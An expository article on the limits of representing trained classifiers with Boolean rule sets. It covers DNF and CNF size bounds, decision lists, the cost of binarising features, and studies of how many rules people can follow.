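# How far Boolean rule sets can represent the decisions of trained classifiers

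## What is a Boolean rule set, and when does it represent a classifier?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as spam or not spam, or likely to repay a loan or not. Most classifiers now in use are trained, which means an algorithm adjusts thousands or billions of numbers until the program's answers fit a set of examples. Nobody can read the result like a page of instructions. A Boolean rule set is a readable classifier made of if-then rules about yes/no properties of the input, so anyone who doubts a decision can look up the rule behind it.

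Su, Wei and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable Two-level Boolean Rule Learning for Classification*, quote an example from medicine. A 45-year-old man has a ten-year risk of coronary heart disease below 5% if he does not smoke, or if his total cholesterol is below 160 and his systolic blood pressure is below 140. The classifier consists of this rule alone, so that a doctor can read it and disagree with it.

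The target model is the trained classifier whose decisions the rules should reproduce. If its inputs are yes/no properties, there is always a rule set that gives exactly the same decisions, although this is less useful than it sounds.

### The forms a rule can take

A binary feature is a yes/no property of an input, such as "smokes". A numeric property such as cholesterol becomes a binary feature when somebody picks a cut-off. The feature "cholesterol below 160" treats 161 and 300 alike. A literal is a binary feature or its negation ("does not smoke"). A term is a conjunction (AND) of literals and serves as the condition of one rule. Several terms joined by OR make a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF). The heart-risk rule is a DNF with two terms. A formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF) is an AND of clauses, each of which is an OR of literals.

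Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*, use a toy classifier small enough to write out in full. It separates common hollyhocks from "other roses". (Hollyhocks are not roses, but nothing depends on it.) There are four features: deciduous foliage (D), heart-shaped leaves (H), large flowers (L) and a light green stem (G). That makes 16 possible plants. Writing 1 for yes and 0 for no, in the order D, H, L, G, the hollyhocks are 1011, 1100, 1101, 1110 and 1111. As a DNF:

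(D AND H) OR (D AND L AND G)

And as a CNF:

D AND (H OR L) AND (H OR G)

Audemard and colleagues print a DNF with four terms rather than two, which is also correct because one function usually has many DNFs. But no single term can represent this function. The plants 1100 and 1011 have only D in common, so a term that accepts both can contain no literal except D, and D alone also accepts 1000, which is not a hollyhock. Su and colleagues state the general result that two-level rules with negations can represent any Boolean function (any function from yes/no inputs to a yes/no output), while one-level rules cannot.

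The terms of a DNF have no order. A rule list, also known as a decision list, does have one: the first rule whose condition holds gives the answer, and a default rule at the end catches whatever is left. Audemard and colleagues give this list for hollyhocks:

1. If D AND H, hollyhock.
2. Otherwise, if NOT D, not a hollyhock.
3. Otherwise, if L AND G, hollyhock.
4. Otherwise, not a hollyhock.

The list is short, but a reader cannot interpret a rule without the rules before it. "If L AND G, hollyhock" is false on its own, because the plant 0011 has large flowers and a light green stem but is not a hollyhock. The rule works in the list only because an earlier rule already classifies every plant without deciduous foliage. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, show the same effect with two features: in "if A, yes; else if B, yes; else no",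 the rule for B applies only when NOT A AND B holds. An unordered collection of rules, called a decision set, avoids this dependence. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) defines a decision set as a set of terms plus a default class for inputs that match none of them. For two classes, this is a DNF with "otherwise, no" attached.

A decision tree tests one feature at a time and branches on the answer until it reaches a leaf node, which is labeled with a class. One tree for hollyhocks tests D first and stops at "no" if the foliage is not deciduous. Otherwise it tests H and stops at "yes" if the leaves are heart-shaped. If they are not, it tests L and then G, and ends at "yes" only if both hold.

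Counts are awkward to express in all of these forms. An m-of-n rule fires when at least m of n listed conditions hold, so "at least 3 of 5" is a single rule. *BoolXLLM* (2026) describes a system whose rules may contain such counts, and reports that a decision tree trained on "at least 3 of 5" had 19 split nodes. A tree that tests the five conditions one at a time, and stops when the remaining ones can no longer change the answer, has 20 leaves and therefore 19 tests. Because the conditions are interchangeable, testing them in a different order doesn't reduce that number.

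A threshold function generalises the count by giving each feature a weight. It equals 1 when the weighted sum reaches a set value. The hollyhock classifier happens to be one:

3D + 2H + L + G ≥ 5

It is not an m-of-n rule over the four features, because an m-of-n rule gives all its conditions equal weight. "At least 3 of 4", for example, would reject 1100 and accept 0111. Some functions, such as "exactly one of A and B", are not threshold functions. The threshold would have to be above zero, because the answer must be "no" when neither feature is true. Each weight would have to reach the threshold alone, because the answer must be "yes" when only one feature is true. The two weights together would then also reach it, so the result would wrongly be "yes" when both features are true.

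Audemard and colleagues also represent the same flower as a random forest (a majority vote of trees), as a weighted vote of three trees, and as two kinds of neural network. They write out all the numbers in one network, which is binarized (its weights and signals are nearly all +1 or −1). It has five hidden units, one for each hollyhock in the list above. With yes as +1 and no as −1, each unit compares the plant with its own row. A perfect match sums to 4 and a single mismatch to 2, so after a bias of −3.5 only a perfect match stays above zero. The network outputs "hollyhock" if any unit's result is above zero.

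### Why a rule set always exists

A Boolean formula can represent any classifier on n binary features, because the classifier's decisions can be listed in a truth table with 2^n rows, one for each possible input. For each row with a positive decision, we write a term that fixes all n features to their values in that row, so the term is true for that input and no other. Joining these terms with OR gives a formula that accepts exactly the inputs the classifier accepts. This construction uses only the classifier's decisions, so it applies equally to a small tree and to a neural network with a billion weights.

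This construction uses one term for each positive row, so it can need nearly 2^n terms. Pippenger (2001), in *The Shortest Disjunctive Normal Form of a Random Boolean Function*, shows that 2^(n−1) terms are always enough. The argument pairs rows that agree on the first n−1 features and differ in the last. If both rows of a pair are negative, the pair needs no term. If both are positive, one term that leaves out the last feature covers them. If only one is positive, one term with all n literals covers it. Each of the 2^(n−1) pairs therefore needs at most one term.

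For the hollyhocks, the rows in each pair share their values of D, H and L, and three of the eight pairs contain a positive row. The pair 101_ contributes the term D AND NOT H AND L AND G, 110_ contributes D AND H AND NOT L, and 111_ contributes D AND H AND L. This gives three terms out of a maximum of eight, and merging the last two into D AND H leaves two.

The upper bound of 2^(n−1) terms cannot be lowered for all functions, because parity (true when an odd number of the n features are true) needs that many. Blais and Tan (2013), in *Approximating Boolean functions with depth-2 circuits*, credit this result to Lupanov in 1961. *A Duality Between Depth-Three Formulas and Approximation by Depth-Two* (2017) notes that the same bound applies to the number of clauses in a CNF, and that parity again needs the maximum.

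So a rule set always exists, but it may be too long to be useful. It can need up to 524,288 terms for 20 features and up to 536,870,912 for 30. Nobody will read a rule set of that length, and a doctor who received one would be no better off than with the original model. It is more useful to ask how many rules a given target model needs and how long they have to be.

*Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (Wesonga, 2026) uses the standard definitions: the size of a DNF is its number of terms, and its width is the number of literals in its longest term. The size of a CNF is its number of clauses. The two-term hollyhock DNF has size 2 and width 3. Audemard and colleagues instead define size as the total number of literals, which gives the same formula a size of 5, so sizes from different papers may not be comparable.

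Blais and Tan explain width geometrically. Each term covers a subcube, which is the set of inputs that match all its literals and can take any value in the other variables. A term with k literals covers 2^(n−k) inputs. D AND H covers four plants, D AND L AND G covers two, and they overlap in 1111, which gives the five hollyhocks. Short terms cover many inputs, so if a target model's positive inputs are scattered, with few neighbours of the same class, short terms would cover negative inputs too.

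Width also limits how long an explanation gets. We can explain a positive decision by quoting a term that holds, but explaining a negative one this way requires a DNF for the negative class. Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel (2025), in *Interpretable DNFs*, therefore count a classifier as interpretable, for a given k, only if both classes have DNFs of width at most k. They prove that such a classifier never needs more than k^k terms, however many features there are. For k = 3 the limit is 27 terms, so a target model that needs more than 27 must also need a term of four or more literals for at least one class.

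### From a tree to a rule set

Decision trees are the easiest trained models to convert. Cooper and colleagues use AND to join the test results along each path from the root to a positive leaf. This gives one term per positive leaf, and the OR of these terms is a DNF for the positive class. The negative leaves give a DNF for the negative class in the same way. The five leaves of the hollyhock tree give the following terms.

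| Class | Terms read off the tree | After simplification |
|---|---|---|
| Hollyhock | D AND H; D AND NOT H AND L AND G | D AND H; D AND L AND G |
| Not a hollyhock | NOT D; D AND NOT H AND NOT L; D AND NOT H AND L AND NOT G | NOT D; NOT H AND NOT L; NOT H AND NOT G |

*On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) notes that this takes time proportional to the size of the tree, and that negating each term of the negative class gives the clauses of a CNF for the positive class. Negating the simplified negative terms above gives the clauses D, (H OR L) and (H OR G).

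No path is longer than the tree is deep, so a tree of depth k gives width at most k for both classes. But a classifier with width k for both classes may need a tree deeper than k. For example, "at least 3 of 5" has a DNF of ten terms, one for each choice of three conditions, and its negative class has a DNF of the same shape, so the width is 3 for both. Cooper and colleagues point out that any tree for it must have depth 5. However, by an inequality in *Shrinkage of Decision Lists and DNF Formulas* (2020), the depth of the shallowest tree is at most the smallest DNF width times the smallest CNF width.

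The simplification step removes literals that are in the term only because of the order of the tests. The tree tests H before L and G, so the term included NOT H, although a plant with D, L and G is a hollyhock whatever its leaves look like. D AND L AND G is a prime implicant, which means that it guarantees the positive decision but no longer does so if any literal is removed. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) also uses prime implicants as the basis for explaining single decisions.

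*Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) automates the whole procedure, using the classical Quine–McCluskey algorithm to simplify the terms of both classes. Minimising a DNF is hard in general, but the problem stays small when the tree has few leaves. The result agrees with the tree on every complete input and can be used to tell whether two trees make the same decisions. The paper applies this to collections of near-optimal trees, meaning all the small trees that fit a data set almost as well as the best one. On COMPAS, a data set about rearrest after release from prison, there were on average about 12,800 such trees but only about 2,100 different decision functions. On a data set about shopping coupons, 666 trees represented only 55 different decision functions.

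### Three things one might want from the rules

So on the coupon data, someone who knows the decision function exactly still has about a dozen trees to choose from. Whether this matters depends on whether the rules extracted from a target model are meant to reproduce every decision, reproduce most decisions, or describe how the model computes its decisions.

A rule set that reproduces every decision of a classifier must agree with it on all possible inputs. For 16 plants, a person can check this by hand. For 30 features, a computer can check all of the roughly one billion rows. For 300 features, there are too many rows to check, so exactness has to be proved from the model's structure, as when the rules are read directly from the leaves of a decision tree. A test on sampled inputs, however large the sample, supports only a claim about most decisions.

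A rule set that reproduces most of a classifier's decisions may be enough. The single rule "if D AND H, hollyhock" disagrees with the full classifier only on plant 1011, so it matches on 15 of 16 plants. It is half the size of the exact rule set. Such a rule is called an ε-approximation with ε = 1/16, because it disagrees with the classifier on at most that fraction of all inputs. The fidelity of a rule set is the share of inputs on which it agrees with the target model, and it depends on how often each input occurs. In a garden where nearly every plant is a 1011, the same rule is nearly always wrong.

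A rule set can match all of a model's decisions without describing how the model computes them. The weighted sum 3D + 2H + L + G, the tree and the binarized network give the same answer for all 16 plants, so a DNF that fits one of them fits them all. But the sum always uses all four features, the tree never checks flower size if the leaves are heart-shaped, and the network compares the plant with five stored rows. Such differences can have practical consequences. McTavish and colleagues give the example of two trees for "A AND B" that test the features in opposite orders. If A is missing and B is false, the tree that starts with A cannot continue, while the other correctly answers no.

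The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes the same distinction. Behavioural interpretability studies input–output pairs and treats the model as a black box, while mechanistic interpretability examines the activations and parameters that produce the output. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets a stricter standard for mechanistic explanations. An explanation's intermediate steps must match the model's activations layer by layer, and producing the same outputs with a different algorithm is not sufficient.

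*The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) constructs a network of four noisy parity units with feedback and a plain feed-forward chain that have identical input–output behaviour at the moment of response. No number of trials that set the input and read the output at that moment can tell them apart. Yet a measure of how far the parts of a system work as an integrated whole is 0.28 bits for the network with feedback and zero for the chain. Recording from a single interior unit does separate them, giving odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

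Examining a network's internals does not always produce a unique explanation either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes experiments on networks trained on Boolean functions. The networks were small enough for the researchers to enumerate every candidate explanation. In every case, more than one explanation passed the tests. Several circuits replicated the model's behaviour, and several algorithms were causally aligned with the same network.

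## Which decisions can no rule set reproduce once the features and rule length are fixed?

A truth table yields an exact rule set only if the target model's inputs are binary features and a term may contain all of them. In practice, neither condition usually holds. Practitioners convert ages, incomes or sentences into a limited list of yes/no features, and they cap the length of a rule so that people can read it. Both choices make some decisions impossible to reproduce, no matter how many rules are added.

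### Inputs that share all their features

Suppose one loan applicant earns 41,000 and another earns 90,000, and the only income feature is "income above 40,000". If the two also match on every other feature, then every rule applies to both or to neither, so any rule set gives them the same answer. If the target model accepts one and rejects the other, the rule set must disagree with the model on one of them.

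The size of this loss is easy to work out. Call each combination of feature values a pattern, z, and let P(z) be the share of inputs that have it. Among the inputs with pattern z, the target model answers yes to some fraction and no to the rest. A rule set has to give one answer for the whole pattern, and the best choice is the target model's more common answer. The highest possible fidelity is therefore

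Σ_z P(z) × max( P(yes | z), P(no | z) )

where yes and no are the target model's decisions. A rule set with one full-length term for each pattern where yes is more common reaches this ceiling. Nothing else that works from the same features can exceed it, so swapping the rules for a large neural network over those features would not help.

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) proves the version for a finite data set. It groups examples with identical features and counts those with the less common label in each group. The total is the smallest number of errors any rule list can make. *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2019) states the same bound for trees. Both papers count errors against the labels in the data, but the argument also works with the target model's decisions instead. In a small sample with many features, most patterns occur only once, so the total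 is near zero and the highest possible agreement with the model looks like 100%, even when it is much lower on new inputs.

A diagonal boundary shows how the lowest possible error depends on the number of cut-offs. Suppose the inputs are points (x, y) spread evenly over the unit square, and the target model outputs yes when y is greater than x. Cutting each axis into m equal intervals, using features such as "x above 0.3", makes m² cells, and a rule set has to assign a single output to each cell. The diagonal splits m of the cells in half. Each cell has area 1/m², so the unavoidable error is m × ½ × 1/m² = 1/(2m). With m = 10 there are 18 features and the error is 5%. Reducing it to 1% takes m = 50 and 98 features.

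The error also depends on where the cut-offs fall. If they alternate between the two axes (x at 1/19, 3/19 and so on, y at 2/19, 4/19 and so on), the same 18 features leave an error of only 1/38, or about 2.6%. The single feature "y greater than x" leaves no error. The ceiling therefore depends on the chosen features, and one better feature can reduce the error more than many extra cut-offs.

Text has the same problem. Suppose the target model flags reports of animals attacking people, and the features record only which words are present. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" then have the same pattern, although the model flags only the first. If 2% of all inputs have this pattern and the model flags three quarters of those, every rule set loses at least half a percentage point of fidelity. A feature for word order would separate the two sentences, but "man bitten by dog" would need another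 feature. Trained detectors can supply richer features, but they also make errors.

### What coarse cut-offs cost in practice

According to *Probabilistic Scoring Lists for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024), turning numbers into binary features inevitably loses information. How much this loss matters varies greatly between experiments.

People choose coarse cut-offs mostly because searching for a good tree becomes too slow without them. *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of about 8.4 × 10^18 possible trees of depth 4 over just 20 binary features. The Adult data set used in its experiments allows 27,237 cut-offs. One common shortcut is to keep three per feature.

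Using coarse features, which have fewer cut-offs, seems to reduce the accuracy of shallow trees only slightly. In *Optimal Classification Trees for Continuous Feature Data Using Dynamic Programming with Branch-and-Bound*, Brita, van der Linden and Demirović (2025) found that optimal trees with access to every cut-off had test accuracy only 0.7% higher on average than optimal trees trained on coarse features. *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction* (2026) reports a gain of about half a percentage point from raising the number of intervals per feature from 5 to 20, over five data sets and trees of depth 2 to 4. However, a tree of depth 4 has at most 15 tests, so it could not use hundreds of cut-offs. Both results compare small trees with each other, so they are weak evidence of how well coarse features can follow a target model with a complicated boundary.

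Even for trees, accuracy doesn't reflect everything lost by using coarse cut-offs. Heile and colleagues enumerated all the trees that fit a data set nearly as well as the best one, adding cut-offs step by step. With coarse cut-offs, the enumeration missed many of these trees and, on some data sets, features that good trees use. An analyst who stopped adding cut-offs early could wrongly conclude that a feature is irrelevant.

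The losses are far larger in *How Simple Can It Get?* (Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar, 2026), which simplifies a fitted formula for financial risk in stages. One stage replaces each number with a yes/no condition at the median. Then either a scorecard gives each condition between 1 and 5 points, or a tally counts the conditions that are met. On loan defaults, predictive performance, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve, fell from 0.885 to 0.329 for the scorecard and 0.300 for the tally. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one would score about 0.10 on these data. Dropping the weights but keeping the numbers lowered the score only to 0.642.

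On credit card fraud, the scorecard fell from 0.675 to 0.018, which is almost useless. This happened because pruning had left three features, whose yes/no conditions allow only eight patterns for 284,807 transactions. A cut at the median also puts half of all transactions on each side, though only 0.17% are fraudulent.

These figures overstate the loss that binary features must cause. A scorecard is only one way of combining the conditions, and Lumadjeng and colleagues fixed the cut-offs at the median to isolate the effect of discarding the numeric values. *Probabilistic Scoring Lists for Interpretable Machine Learning* describes a method that loses less information. It tries the candidate cut-offs for a feature and keeps the one that leaves the least uncertainty about the class. It can do this during training, choosing each new cut-off in light of the features already selected.

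### Rules of limited length

Now suppose the features are good enough and the only restriction is that each term has at most k literals. A DNF under this restriction is a k-DNF, and a CNF whose clauses have at most k literals is a k-CNF. *Learning Decision Lists* (Rivest, 1987) introduced the k-decision list, an ordered list of rules whose conditions have at most k literals each.

k-decision lists can represent every function that a k-DNF or k-CNF can. A k-DNF becomes a list with the rule "if this term holds, yes" for each term, in any order, followed by "otherwise, no". The negation of a k-CNF is a k-DNF, so swapping every yes and no in the negation's list gives a list for the k-CNF. Trees of depth k convert to k-DNFs, so k-decision lists cover them too. Therefore, if no k-decision list can represent a function, no k-DNF, k-CNF or tree of depth k can either.

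Order adds a lot of power. Kohavi and Benson (1993), in *Research Note on Decision Lists*, give a family of functions that need only two literals per rule in a list but need every feature in a single term or clause otherwise. With ten features, A and B1 to B9, the answer is yes when exactly one of these two statements is true: "A holds" and "all nine Bs hold". A list for it can run as follows:

1. For each B: if A AND NOT that B, yes. (Nine rules.)
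2. For each B: if NOT that B, no. (Nine rules.)
3. If A, no.
4. Otherwise, yes.

A DNF cannot reproduce these decisions with short terms. When A is false and all the Bs are true, the answer is yes, but changing any one of the ten features turns it into no. A term that covers this input must therefore fix all ten. When all ten features are true, the answer is no, and changing any one of them turns it into yes, so a CNF needs a ten-literal clause as well.

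Kohavi and Benson wrote their note to repair a proof by Rivest, who had wrongly assumed that a function with a prime implicant of t literals cannot have a DNF with shorter terms. The formula (V AND W AND X) OR (NOT V AND Y AND Z) is a counterexample, because each term has three literals but W AND X AND Y AND Z is a prime implicant. Rivest's theorem that k-decision lists can represent more functions than k-DNFs and k-CNFs together still holds.

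But even k-decision lists cannot represent parity on k+1 features. Any satisfiable term with at most k literals leaves out at least one of the features. Flipping that feature changes the parity but not whether the term holds, so the term covers equal numbers of odd and even inputs. The first rule in the list that can fire gives the same answer for every input its term covers, so it is wrong for half of them. Later rules cannot correct these errors, because the first matching rule decides the output.

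The proof uses only the fact that no term of k literals determines the value of parity, and some counts share this property. Knowing whether two of the conditions hold never determines whether at least 3 of 5 do, so "at least 3 of 5" has no 2-decision list. Similarly, "at least 11 of 21" has no k-decision list for any k up to 10. Counts are probably the more realistic concern, since a model that adds up many weak pieces of evidence behaves roughly like a count.

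Rivest also gives an efficient procedure for finding a k-decision list that fits a set of examples, if one exists. The procedure looks for a term of at most k literals that matches at least one remaining example and whose matching examples all have the same answer. It adds a rule with that term and answer, deletes the matching examples and repeats. If examples remain but no such term exists, no k-decision list fits the full set. A list that did would also fit the remaining examples, and its first rule to fire on any of them would contain such a term. This argument holds for lists of any length. Repeating a term has no effect, so a list never needs more rules than there are terms, and with 100 features there are 20,001 usable terms of at most two literals.

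A rule set that cannot reproduce a classifier's decisions exactly can still get most of them right. For parity on three features, a list of six two-literal rules and a default gets seven of the eight inputs right. The first rule covers two inputs and gets one of them wrong. Each later rule covers one new input and one that an earlier rule has already decided.

### When every decision has a short reason

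A decision made by a short rule in a list can still require a long reason. In the ten-feature list above, the input with all features true reaches the rule "if A, no", which has a single literal. But it reaches that rule only because eighteen earlier rules did not match, and a complete reason for the decision has to mention all ten features.

Cooper and colleagues therefore set a stricter standard. Every input must have a short reason for its decision, meaning at most k literals that are true of the input and guarantee the decision. This is equivalent to their condition that both classes have k-DNFs. If both classes have k-DNFs, every input satisfies some term in the k-DNF for its class, and that term is a short reason. Conversely, if every input has a short reason, joining all the reasons for each class with OR gives a k-DNF for that class.

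A decision can lack a short reason in this sense even when a small change would reverse it. Under parity, changing any single feature reverses the decision, yet the only sufficient reason lists every feature. Knowing which change would reverse the decision might satisfy a rejected applicant, but it would tell an auditor very little about what the decision rested on.

The standard is strict when k is small. For k = 2, Cooper and colleagues list every form the classifier can take: (a AND b) OR (c AND d), and two others that add one or two more pairs of the same four literals. So a classifier with a two-literal reason for every decision can depend on at most four features, however many the data set has.

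For general k, their limit of k^k terms applies, which already allows 3,125 terms for k = 5. The proof rests on the fact that every yes-term must conflict with every no-term, since otherwise some input would satisfy both. Pick any no-term. It has at most k literals, and each yes-term contains the negation of at least one of them. So at least 1/k of the yes-terms share a literal. Keep those terms, treat the shared literal as true, and pick a no-term that is still possible. By the same argument, at least 1/k of the remaining yes-terms share a second literal. After k rounds, at least 1/k^k of the original yes-terms share k literals. But no term has more than k literals, so only one term can contain all of them, and the original number was at most k^k. (If no no-term remains possible before round k, the shared literals already guarantee a yes. Only one prime implicant can contain them, and the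 bound holds again.)

Some classifiers need all k^k terms. For example, suppose three committees of three members each vote on a proposal, which fails if any committee rejects it unanimously. The failures need only three terms, one per committee. A term for passing has to name one supporter from each committee, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 terms. All 27 are necessary, because the three people named in a term might be the proposal's only supporters. With five committees of five, the passes need 3,125 terms and the failures need five, so it makes more sense to write the rules for failure.

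Knowing that such classifiers have a short description does not provide a way to find one. Cooper and colleagues propose a restricted family that is easier to search, the nested k-DNFs. Their terms are drawn from a table of literals with k rows and k columns. Each term takes zero or more literals from the left end of each row, with at most k in total. For k = 2, with rows "A, B" and "C, D", the two-literal terms are A AND B, C AND D, and A AND C. Reasons for a "no" decision need at most k literals. A term that includes a literal also includes everything to its left in that row, so at most one literal per row has to fail to block all the terms.

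Nested k-DNFs overlap with decision trees but do not contain them. The formula (A AND B) OR (C AND D) is a nested 2-DNF, but a tree for it needs depth 4. A nested k-DNF can use at most k² features, while a tree of depth k can use up to 2^k − 1. A majority vote over 2k − 1 features has reasons of length k, but no nested k-DNF can represent it when k is 3 or more.

Cooper and colleagues compared nested k-DNFs with trees from CART, a standard tree-growing algorithm, on 11 data sets for k from 2 to 6. They call the accuracies comparable overall, which is fair for many of the data sets but not all. On the COMPAS rearrest data at k = 6, a nested DNF had 66.5% accuracy with about 6 terms, and the tree had 67.0% with about 51 leaves (the leaves cover both classes, while the terms cover one). On the diabetes data, the nested DNF was about two points better. But on tic-tac-toe it had 78%, or 79% when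 trained on the opposite class, against 92% for the tree. That is a poor result, because eight terms of three literals, one for each winning line, are enough to define exactly when X has won. The training method is a simple heuristic, so a better search might close some of the gap. All these figures measure accuracy on labeled data, not fidelity to another model.

### How many rules can people follow?

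The right limit on a rule set's length depends on what readers can manage. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested this in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, using invented rules about aliens' food preferences and medical treatment so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. The rule sets in their length experiment had 2, 5 or 10 lines. Participants had to work out the recommendation for a given alien, check a recommendation, or say whether changing one fact would change the outcome.

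People took about one second longer to answer correctly for each extra line, and about six seconds longer for each newly defined concept. They were 8 to 13 seconds slower when a concept had its own name and definition than when its conditions were repeated wherever they applied. None of these variations had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. The kind of question mattered more, as people were slower and less accurate when asked what would happen if a fact changed. An earlier version of the study, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), likewise found that longer rule sets made people slower and less satisfied but had little effect on accuracy.

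The study by Lage and colleagues does not show that length is harmless. The researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed, and kept only the 367 of 900 recruits who had passed the practice questions. No rule set had more than ten main lines. Every question was about a single case, so participants never had to say what the rules do overall or find a rule that should not be there. If one second per line held for much longer rule sets, which is a guess, 27 rules would take about half a minute per decision and 3,125 would take 52 minutes. The study also provides little evidence about the number of literals in a condition, because the researchers lengthened the recommendations instead, where each extra item added about two seconds.

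A cap on literals may also be the wrong measure for some rules. Lumadjeng and colleagues showed 36 people several versions of the same financial classifiers, including a tally that flags a loan when at least 6 of 7 conditions hold. As a DNF, this tally needs seven terms of six literals each, so a cap of five would forbid it. Yet for every version, including the tally, between 92% and 100% of answers correctly identified how a given condition affected the prediction. Identifying one condition's effect is easier than deciding a whole case, and the sample was small. The AI researchers chose the scorecard or the tally for practical use in 72% of their assessments, while people from finance mostly preferred a plain sentence listing which features should be high and which low.

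## Which decisions take too many rules to write down exactly?

An exact rule set always exists if the features record everything the target model depends on and rules can have any length, but it can be very large. Some decisions that take one sentence to describe need hundreds of thousands of rules, and short proofs show that no smaller rule set can represent them exactly.

### Parity and majority

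Parity, which is true when an odd number of features are true, needs 524,288 terms on 20 features, the most that any function on 20 features can need. A term that omits a feature covers both odd and even inputs, which is also why short rules fail on parity. Each term must therefore include all 20 features, so it covers only one input, and half of the 2^20 inputs are odd. Covering the even inputs instead takes just as many terms.

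A majority vote is much closer to what a model might plausibly do, and it is nearly as bad. Suppose the answer is yes when at least 11 of 21 features are true, and take an input with exactly 11 true features. Any term that covers this input must include all 11, because a term that left one out would also cover the input where that feature is false, which has only ten true features. A term that includes all 11 cannot cover any other input with exactly 11 true features. The DNF therefore needs a separate term for each way of choosing 11 features from 21, which makes 352,716 terms. The negative class, in which at least 11 features are false, needs the same number.

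Blais and Tan credit Quine (1954) with this bound and with the result that majority is the worst case among monotone functions. A function is monotone if making a feature true never changes a yes to a no. Its DNF needs only one term for each minimal set of true features that guarantees a yes, and no such set contains another. By Sperner's theorem, a collection of sets like this is largest when it consists of all the sets of half the features. People often want a model to be monotone so that, for example, a higher income never turns a loan approval into a refusal, but monotonicity does not guarantee a short rule set.

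### Most functions have no short description at all

Blais and Tan quote a theorem of Korshunov and Kuznetsov that the smallest DNF of a random function on n features has between 1 and 1.54 times 2^n / (log n × log log n) terms, with logarithms to base 2. The formula is exact only in the limit of large n, but if it is already accurate at n = 20, the smallest DNF has between 115,000 and 177,000 terms. The terms are also long, with at least 15 literals each in any DNF of nearly every function on 20 features.

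A simple count gives a weaker bound that also covers rule lists. Each feature can appear in a term, appear negated or be absent, so there are 3^20 terms, or about 3.5 billion. A rule pairs a term with one of two answers, so there are about 7 billion possible rules. The number of lists with 32,000 rules is at most 7 billion to the power 32,000, or about 2^1,046,000. There are 2^1,048,576 functions on 20 features, so lists of that length can represent fewer than one in 2^2,000 of them.

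This count is weaker evidence against rules than it seems, because it applies to every notation. Most functions on 20 features take about a million bits to specify in any language. A trained classifier with a thousand 8-bit weights takes only 8,000 bits, so it cannot be a typical function. Parity and majority are more informative examples because each can be described in one sentence, so the length of their rule sets comes from the rule format.

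### Short rules for one class, a million for the other

The two classes of a classifier can need very different numbers of terms. Suppose a fraud filter has 40 features in 20 pairs and flags a transaction when both features of any pair are true:

(x1 AND x2) OR (x3 AND x4) OR … OR (x39 AND x40)

This DNF has 20 terms of two literals. A DNF for the transactions that pass needs 2^20 terms, or 1,048,576.

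Exactly one feature of each pair is true in 2^20 of the transactions, and all of these pass. A term that covers one of them must contain the negation of every feature that is false in it. If a negation were missing, the term would also cover the transaction with that feature made true, which is flagged because it contains a complete pair. In every other transaction of this kind, at least one of the negated features is true, so the term does not cover it.

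Since each of these terms becomes a clause when negated, writing the filter as a CNF would also take 1,048,576 clauses.

Whether this matters depends on what people expect from an explanation. Cooper and colleagues require short reasons for negative decisions too. This filter fails that standard because a complete reason for passing must include a false feature from each of the 20 pairs, though that is still only 20 literals for one transaction. The million terms arise only in a standalone rule set covering every transaction that passes, and an analyst who accepts "none of the 20 rules applied" as an explanation doesn't need one.

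### What order adds

A rule list can express that answer with one rule for each pair and a default, "otherwise, pass", so 21 rules decide both classes. In general, according to *Shrinkage of Decision Lists and DNF Formulas*, a list needs at most one more rule than the number of terms in the DNF or clauses in the CNF, whichever is smaller.

Order can help far more when the rules alternate between yes and no. Krause, in *On the Computational Power of Boolean Decision Lists*, uses the comparison of two binary numbers as an example. Suppose x and y have 20 binary digits each, the 40 digits are the features, and the answer is yes when x is at least y. A list can start from the highest digit:

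1. If x has a 1 there and y has a 0, yes.
2. If x has a 0 there and y has a 1, no.
3. Apply the same two rules to the next digit, and so on down to the last.
4. Otherwise, yes.

That makes 40 rules of two literals each, plus the default. A DNF needs more than a million terms. Suppose one term covered both the input (5, 5) and the input (9, 9). Its literals about x would hold for both 5 and 9, and so would its literals about y, so it would also cover (5, 9), where the answer is no. The same holds for any two inputs with x equal to y, so each of these 2^20 inputs needs its own term. The smallest DNF is larger than that, because these terms miss some of the other inputs where the answer is yes. One digit takes two terms, and each further digit doubles the number and adds one, which gives 1,572,863 terms for 20 digits.

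The class "x is less than y" is no easier to write down. A term that covered both (4, 5) and (8, 9) would also cover (8, 5), which is outside the class. The same problem arises for any two pairs of the form (k, k + 1), so the DNF needs 1,048,575 terms. The CNF is also very large, but the rule list has 41 rules.

### Where order does not help

A rule list needs at least 3,326 rules, including the default, to compute the parity of 20 features (whether the number of true features is odd or even). The proof uses the 3^20 partial settings, in which each feature is fixed to true, fixed to false or left free. Each partial setting is assigned to the first rule in the list that matches any input consistent with it. That rule decides every consistent input it matches, so all those inputs must have the same parity. Its term must therefore contain every free feature, since flipping a free feature outside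 the term would change the parity but not the answer. For any setting assigned to a given rule, each feature in the term is either free or fixed to the value the term requires, and every other feature is fixed to true or false. That leaves two options per feature, so each rule is assigned at most 2^20 partial settings, and covering all 3^20 takes at least 3,326 rules.

A single rule can serve at most 2^20 partial settings in this way, because each of the 20 features has only two options. A feature in the rule's term must be free or have the value that the term requires, and a feature outside the term must be fixed at either value. The list therefore needs at least 3^20 / 2^20 = 1.5^20 rules, which is just over 3,325. For 100 features the bound is about 4 × 10^17.

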